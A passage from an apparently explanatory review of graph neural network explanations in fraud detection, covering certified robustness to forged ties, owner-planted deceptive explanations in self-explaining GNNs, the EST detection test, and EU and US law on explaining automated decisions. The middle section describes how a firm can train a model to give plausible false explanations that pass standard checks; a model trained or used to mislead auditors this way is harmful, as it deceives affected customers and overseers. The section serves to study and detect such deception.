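Here n(y) and n(b) are the votes for the winning class and the runner-up. The second condition guarantees that at least λ of the k edges in the explanation stay in it after the attack. This requires that at most k − λ outside edges overtake them in votes. So l is the explanatory edge with the λ-th most votes, and h is the outside edge with the (k − λ + 1)-th most, where the outside edges include up to M that the attacker might add.

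Suppose the graphs vote 50 to 20 for "fraud". Fourteen changes could at worst make the vote 36 to 34, so the prediction is safe against that many. If edge l has 40 votes and edge h has 29, the explanation is safe against only five changes, so the overall guarantee covers five.

On artificial graphs with about 16 edges each, XGNNCert guaranteed that at least two correct edges would stay in the explanation after an average of 6.2 arbitrary changes. That is a lot of changes for such small graphs, but two edges are a small part of the explanation. XGNNCert did better in practice, where the researchers' own 2024 attack, limited to two changes, replaced at most 7% of the edges in its explanations, compared with 48% to 84% for an earlier defence without a guarantee.

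The guarantee comes at some cost in accuracy. These results are for PGExplainer and a graph convolutional network with 70 groups, where explanation accuracy is the share of the returned edges that belong to the correct explanation:

| Dataset | Explanation accuracy: original | Explanation accuracy: XGNNCert | Prediction accuracy: original | Prediction accuracy: XGNNCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, "house" pattern | 74% | 73% | 92% | 91% |
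| Artificial, "diamond" pattern | 75% | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Artificial, "wheel" pattern | 63% | 57% | 92% | 90% |
| Molecules, benzene rings | 55% | 47% | 76% | 72% |
| Molecules, fluoride and carbonyl | 53% | 37% | 71% | 69% |

Li and colleagues describe these accuracies as close to the originals. That is fair for the first two rows, but explanation accuracy in the last row falls by nearly a third. With 50 groups it fell less, to 45% instead of 37%, but fewer groups generally mean a weaker guarantee.

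XGNNCert would also be hard to use at a payment firm. It needs about 70 times as much computation as a single explanation, and for a million accounts it would add roughly ten trillion pairs. The firm could apply it to one customer's neighbourhood at a time, but the proof compares graphs with the same nodes, and a forged tie can bring new accounts into that neighbourhood. For the same reason, the proof doesn't directly cover Dev's trick of opening new accounts. The main proof and all the reported tests are for models that classify whole graphs, not single nodes.

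### Reasons chosen by the model's owner

Robustness to forged ties is no protection against a firm that wants its explanations to mislead. Self-explaining GNNs such as GSAT look like a remedy, because they build the explanation into the prediction:

f(G) = g( e(G) )

An extractor e selects part of the graph G, and a classifier g makes the prediction from that part alone, so the rest of the graph seems unable to affect the prediction.

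The extractor has access to the whole graph, so it can encode the answer in the nodes it selects for the classifier. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each graph has red and blue nodes, plus one green and one violet node, and the task is to decide whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then selects the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node if not. The classifier only has to recognise the colour. The model is always right, but its explanation is always a node that appears in every graph, whatever the answer.

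The payment firm could do the same. Its extractor could add up the disputes of a customer's contacts, then select the account's currency if the account should be flagged and its time zone if not. Ana would be told that the model based its decision on her currency.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that several types of self-explaining GNN can reach the best possible performance with such explanations. To plant one, the owner adds a second term to the training error,

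L = L_classification + L_explanation

where L_explanation is small when the extractor selects the parts that the owner wants people to see. The researchers tried this on the coloured graphs, images of digits, molecules and sentences, planting irrelevant parts such as background pixels and punctuation. These are the results for GSAT:

| Data | Accuracy, normal training | Accuracy, planted explanations | Match with planted explanation (F1) | Rejected by a standard test | Rejected by EST |
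|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured graphs | 100% | 99% | 99.7% | 12% | 49% |
| Digits | 95% | 94% | 94% | 65% | 100% |
| Molecules | 81% | 80% | 95% | 21% | 94% |
| Sentences | 84% | 83% | 97% | 51% | 62% |

Accuracy hardly suffers, so nobody could detect the deception from the model's performance. The standard test in the table removes everything outside the explanation and checks whether the prediction stays the same. If the explanation is the green node, removing the rest leaves no red or blue nodes, so blue doesn't outnumber red. The extractor therefore selects green again, and the explanation passes the test.

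The researchers' own test, EST (Extension Sufficiency Test), tries many partial removals:

EST(R, G) = max d( f(G), f(G′) ), over every G′ that contains R and is contained in G

R is the explanation, and d measures how much the prediction changes. If we keep the green node but remove enough red nodes, blue nodes will outnumber red ones and the prediction will change. The green node therefore can't have been the whole reason for the original prediction.

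EST was the most consistent of the eight tests compared, but with 50 tries per explanation it still accepted about half of the false explanations on the coloured graphs. More tries raised the rejection rate to about 65%. EST can also reject true explanations, because a graph with many parts missing may be unlike anything in the model's training data. It can't detect padding, where an explanation includes irrelevant reasons along with the true ones. In an extreme case, GSAT selected the entire sentence every time after normal training on the sentences, and EST rejected none of these explanations.

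Misleading explanations also arise by accident, so they don't prove bad intent. After normal training, another self-explaining GNN classified 87% of the digits correctly while highlighting background pixels, and EST rejected over 99% of its explanations. An earlier study, *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023), found that explanations from such models aren't guaranteed to be faithful and that their faithfulness varies widely across datasets.

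None of the 2026 tests used social or financial data, and all involved classifying whole graphs. Azzolin and colleagues argue that the attack also works for single nodes, since an extractor could encode the number of red and blue neighbours in the same way. The attack requires the owner to control how the model is trained, as a firm that builds its own fraud detector does.

A careful firm would choose a more plausible explanation than a currency. In a further experiment, the researchers trained models to give explanations very close to what people would expect, but which left out attributes the models relied on. A firm could therefore cite a customer's disputed payments and leave out her contacts, and an analyst would have no reason to look further.

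### What an analyst can conclude when nothing looks suspicious

An explanation with no suspicious ties is weak evidence that nobody has forged any. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a cleared account has one forged tie, and would recognise that tie if the explanation showed it. In GEAttack's results on Cora, 65% of forged edges appeared in the top 15. At that rate, a clean explanation lowers the chance to about 4%. With the ACM results, it is still about 6%. Both figures are optimistic because they assume the analyst would recognise the forged tie, and a forged tie to an honest customer looks like any other.

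The analyst can learn more by changing the graph and running the model again. *PROVEX* (2025), a system that explains computer intrusion alerts to security analysts, tests the links its explainer ranks highest this way. In one case, removing the link that showed a web server starting a command shell cut the anomaly score by 78% and cancelled the alert. Removing two low-ranked links cut the score by only 3% and 1%.

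That test shows that the named links matter, but not that they are the whole reason. A deceptive self-explaining model could pass it, because its classifier depends on the planted signal and may change its answer when the signal is removed. The analyst should also keep the named links and remove different combinations of the others, as EST does. If the prediction changes, the explanation may have left something out. If it never changes, the analyst has more reason to trust the explanation, though only for the combinations tried.

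Someone outside the firm can't run these tests without permission to submit altered graphs. If the firm has a motive to hide how its model works and has chosen what the explanation shows, a harmless-looking explanation is no evidence that the model is harmless, because the firm would have produced the same explanation for a harmful model.

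## What the law requires to be explained and allows to be withheld

The payment firm may want to say little about Ana's flag, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not require it to release scores for each account's features. But the kind of explanation that the EU's highest court has suggested could reveal Ana's tie to Ben more directly than those scores would. Some papers on attacks assume that the law leaves firms no choice but to explain. Sahoo and colleagues, who designed the PrivX attack, cite mainly the GDPR when they write that regulation obliges firms to release explanations and that feature scores would meet the requirement.

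### What the GDPR lets a person ask for

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that a firm bases solely on automated processing and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. A firm may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people see the data a firm holds about them. It also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", at least for decisions covered by Article 22.

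Most outputs of relational models fall outside Article 22. A film recommendation has no legal or similarly significant effect on anyone, and if a fraud analyst genuinely reconsiders each flag before freezing an account, the freeze is not solely automated. But having a human make the final decision doesn't always avoid Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it.

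The right also belongs to the person whose data it is, so Ana can ask only about herself. She can't use it to get the explanations of half the accounts in the network, which the standard PrivX attacker has.

### The explanation the Court of Justice asked for

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the leading case on what the firm has to tell her. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested her credit standing was very good.

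A court in Vienna had to decide what else the agency had to tell CK, and appointed an expert. The expert said the agency should give her the data about her that it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The agency should also supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule over twelve months, so that she could check all this. The value for each factor is similar to the feature scores that Sahoo and colleagues have in mind. The list of scores might also have exposed information about other customers.

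The Court of Justice held that CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It did not adopt the expert's list. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet the Court's standard. The explanation must let her understand which of her personal data the agency used, and the agency can't refuse to give one because its model is complicated. The Court added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result.

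That suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation, but it is only one acceptable format, so a short list of factors might also be enough. A table of 1,433 gradients, like the one Grad produces for one paper in Cora, is neither concise nor intelligible. GraphLIME would probably give Ana the explanation "disputed payments", which is concise but would mislead her because she has none.

For Ana, the counterfactual is "without the login on the shared tablet, we would not have flagged you". It is short, true and useful if she wants to contest the flag, but it also identifies Ben. A counterfactual reveals less than gradients do to an attacker who compares thousands of explanations, but it does more harm to the one third party it concerns.

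A differentially private counterfactual would protect Ben better, but it probably wouldn't meet the Court's standard. Most of PrivCFS's suggestions for ordinary papers didn't change the prediction, and a suggestion that usually fails doesn't describe how the firm actually reached its decision.

### When the explanation contains someone else's data

Under Article 15(4) of the GDPR, a person's right to a copy of their data must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others. The preamble applies this limit to access in general and includes trade secrets among the protected rights, but adds that a firm should not use it to withhold all information.

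The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a firm cannot decide for itself what to leave out of an explanation. If the firm believes that an explanation contains trade secrets or protected data about third parties, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

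So Ana has no automatic right to see Ben's record, and Ben can't veto its disclosure. The judgment also doesn't set out a procedure for asking Ben. The argument over his data would be between Ana, who wants to see it, and the firm, which may care more about protecting its model than about protecting his privacy.

The procedure suits a credit score based on one woman's data better than a score from a GNN. A GNN's score can draw on data about hundreds of third parties, so nearly every complete explanation would contain their data. If a firm with a million customers froze 1% of their accounts in a year and everyone affected asked why, it could have to send the authority 10,000 files.

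The Court also expects firms to communicate, wherever possible, in a way that doesn't infringe other people's rights. If careful wording can explain the flag without disclosing anything about Ben, the firm has no conflict to refer to anyone. This would work for a computer in a public library, but not for Ana's tablet.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, which applies even if the decision was not fully automated. Under *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission, people can ask an organisation that used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must affect them significantly, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Other laws can create exceptions, and the right applies only where EU law does not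 already provide it. Like the GDPR, the article does not mention feature scores.

The start date of Article 86 is confusing. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Days earlier, amendments that the Commission had proposed in November 2025 came into force. They left Article 86 unchanged but postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. For the uses that Article 86 covers, those rules now start on 2 December 2027.

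While the amendments were still a proposal, the Commission noted that Article 86 might already apply but would have no practical effect, because no system would yet count as high-risk (slides reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII*, 2025). In practice, the right therefore begins on 2 December 2027. Even after that, the Act will cover a system that was already in use only if its design changes significantly, so a firm that keeps its old model could avoid the duty for years. Public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

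Ana would probably not benefit anyway. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) reports that the Commission reads this exception narrowly, so fraud detection must be the system's main intended purpose. Money-laundering checks don't fall under the exception, but they often aren't high-risk either, because they don't normally assess creditworthiness. If the payment firm also used Ana's score to decide whether to lend to her, the exception might no longer apply. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

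Public authorities face a stricter rule. For example, the European Commission's *Essential Services* treats a system that checks sickness benefit applications for signs of fraud as high-risk, even if a case handler investigates every flag, because a flag can delay or block the benefit. A flagged applicant would have a right under Article 86 that a flagged bank customer lacks, although both may have rights under the GDPR.

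### What the Digital Services Act requires of recommenders

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a much more general explanation. Under Article 27, online platforms must set out in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have to change them. The explanation must include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling.

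A shop could comply by stating that it recommends products bought by people the user follows. Neither article requires it to add "because your friend Ben bought it", so a platform that names friends in its explanations can't justify the disclosure by citing these duties.

Fake reviewers have a stronger claim to an explanation. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a review or suspends an account over what its owner posted must give a statement of reasons, including the facts it relied on and whether it used automated means. If someone else reported the review, the platform may name that person only where strictly necessary. The duty doesn't apply to deceptive high-volume commercial content, so an operator who floods a site with fake reviews, and is likely to exploit an explanation, may not get one. Someone who posts a single fake review usually will.

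### Secrecy about suspicion reports

Payment firms and banks must also report suspected proceeds of crime, including fraud, to the authorities. Article 39 of the current EU anti-money-laundering directive forbids the firm to tell Ben, or third parties, that it has reported him or that an analysis is or may be under way. A regulation that applies from July 2027 keeps this ban. It also entitles customers to an explanation of certain automated decisions, such as a refusal to keep them as customers, except in relation to a suspicion report.

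Similarly, under the US Bank Secrecy Act, a financial institution may not tell anyone involved in a transaction that it has reported the transaction, or reveal information that would show that a report exists. But the underlying payments and logins don't become secret just because a report mentions them.

These rules restrict what the firm can tell Ana even if it never suspected her. Telling her "we have reported an account linked to yours" would disclose the report on Ben to a third person who lives with him.

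Refusing to explain a flag can also reveal that the firm has reported the customer. Suppose 1,000 flagged customers ask for explanations, and the firm has reported 100 of them. If it refuses only those 100, each refusal reveals a report. If it also refuses 300 of the others at random, a refusal still raises the chance that a customer has been reported from 10% to 25%. An explanation reveals nothing about a report only if it looks the same whether or not the firm has reported the customer.

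That gives a cautious firm a reason to send everyone the same vague message, which would be unfair to Ana and hard to reconcile with the GDPR. Article 23 allows restrictions on the right of access only through legislation, and only where they are necessary and proportionate, so the firm would have to find a law that covers Ana's case.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US credit law comes closest to requiring a feature explanation. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons, or tell applicants they can request them. Stating only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. But according to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

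The resulting list resembles GraphLIME's top K features, with K at most 4 and no scores. It gives ExplainSim far less to compare than a full set of gradients. The lender also has to give the list only to the applicant, and only for credit decisions, so these rules would not entitle Ana to reasons if an ordinary payment account were frozen.

If a lender refuses a customer's loan application and also files a suspicion report about her, it must state its reasons for the refusal without revealing the report. This is usually possible because the reasons are facts independent of the report, such as an income that the lender could not verify. It becomes difficult if the only accurate reason is that the lender suspects a crime, because a vague answer could breach the credit rules and a precise one could reveal the report.

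### What each reader could learn about Ana and Ben

Suppose the payment firm is in the EU, its software froze Ana's account without human review, and it has not reported anyone. The table applies the rules to her case:

| Reader | What the firm could explain | What the reader would learn about Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Her own data and score; that the flag came from a shared device and not from her payments; that without the shared login there would be no flag | No name and no number of disputes, but she would know that the firm means Ben |
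| The firm's fraud analyst | The full calculation, with each account's contribution | His name, his 18 disputed payments and the phone he shares with Dev, if the case requires them |
| Data protection authority or court | Everything it needs to check the explanation, including what the firm withheld from Ana | Whatever bears on the dispute |
| The public | The kinds of data the model uses, such as shared devices and disputed payments | Nothing |

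The first row is the contentious one. If the firm thinks even this wording reveals too much about Ben, it has to let the authority or a court decide. There is a good argument for allowing the wording, since Ana already knows about the tablet and can't contest the flag without knowing that the tablet caused it. The argument for giving her the number of Ben's disputes is much weaker, because she doesn't need it to show that she is honest.

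A suspicion report would change the first row. The firm would not be allowed to tell Ana about the report, and national law might let the firm withhold more.

If a fraud analyst had genuinely made the decision, Ana might lose the right to an explanation of the logic but would keep the right to her own data. That data should include her score, because the Court treats a profile that a firm generates about someone as that person's data. The record of her login on the tablet is both her data and Ben's.

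### Different versions, query limits and review by an authority

Giving each reader a different version keeps the most revealing details away from the people who could misuse them. Ana never sees the phone that Ben and Dev share, and the public sees no ties. But an analyst could leak the full version, customers could combine their versions, and Ana can still recognise Ben in hers.

The case for withholding explanations is strongest when the recipient is a business partner, which the table does not list. A partner with explanations for thousands of accounts is the most likely to use the link inference attacks, and none of these laws gives it a right to those explanations. The firm can refuse the partner without withholding anything from Ana. Releasing feature scores in bulk is therefore a business decision, and regulation does little to justify it.

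Query limits have some support in the GDPR. Its preamble gives people access "at reasonable intervals", without fixing a number, and Article 12(5) lets a firm refuse or charge for requests that are manifestly excessive, in particular because they are repetitive. The firm also has to explain only decisions it has made. It doesn't have to let anyone submit invented data to see what the model would do. LinkTeller depends on such queries, so the firm can block it without limiting Ana's rights.

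Limits on repeated requests do little when a single answer is enough, as with a counterfactual that points to a tie or the XposedMIA attack. A gang with 50 accounts could also avoid the limits by making one request per account, each reasonable on its own.

Review by an authority prevents Ana from learning about Ben before someone independent has considered his interests. The authority can also check whether the firm's explanation is accurate, which Ana can't do herself. The explanation given to CK contradicted the decision, and a firm can train a model to give harmless-looking reasons. The authority can demand all the information it needs, so it could ask the firm to rerun the model with different ties removed. Its staff have a duty of professional secrecy, which limits the risk of a further leak.

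But it can only supplement an explanation to Ana, since the Court does not accept a complete refusal to provide information. It is also slow. CK's case produced a final judgment in October 2019, but more than five years later the courts were still working out what the agency had to tell her. An authority that received 10,000 files a year would probably examine only a few closely, and Ana's account might stay frozen while she waited.
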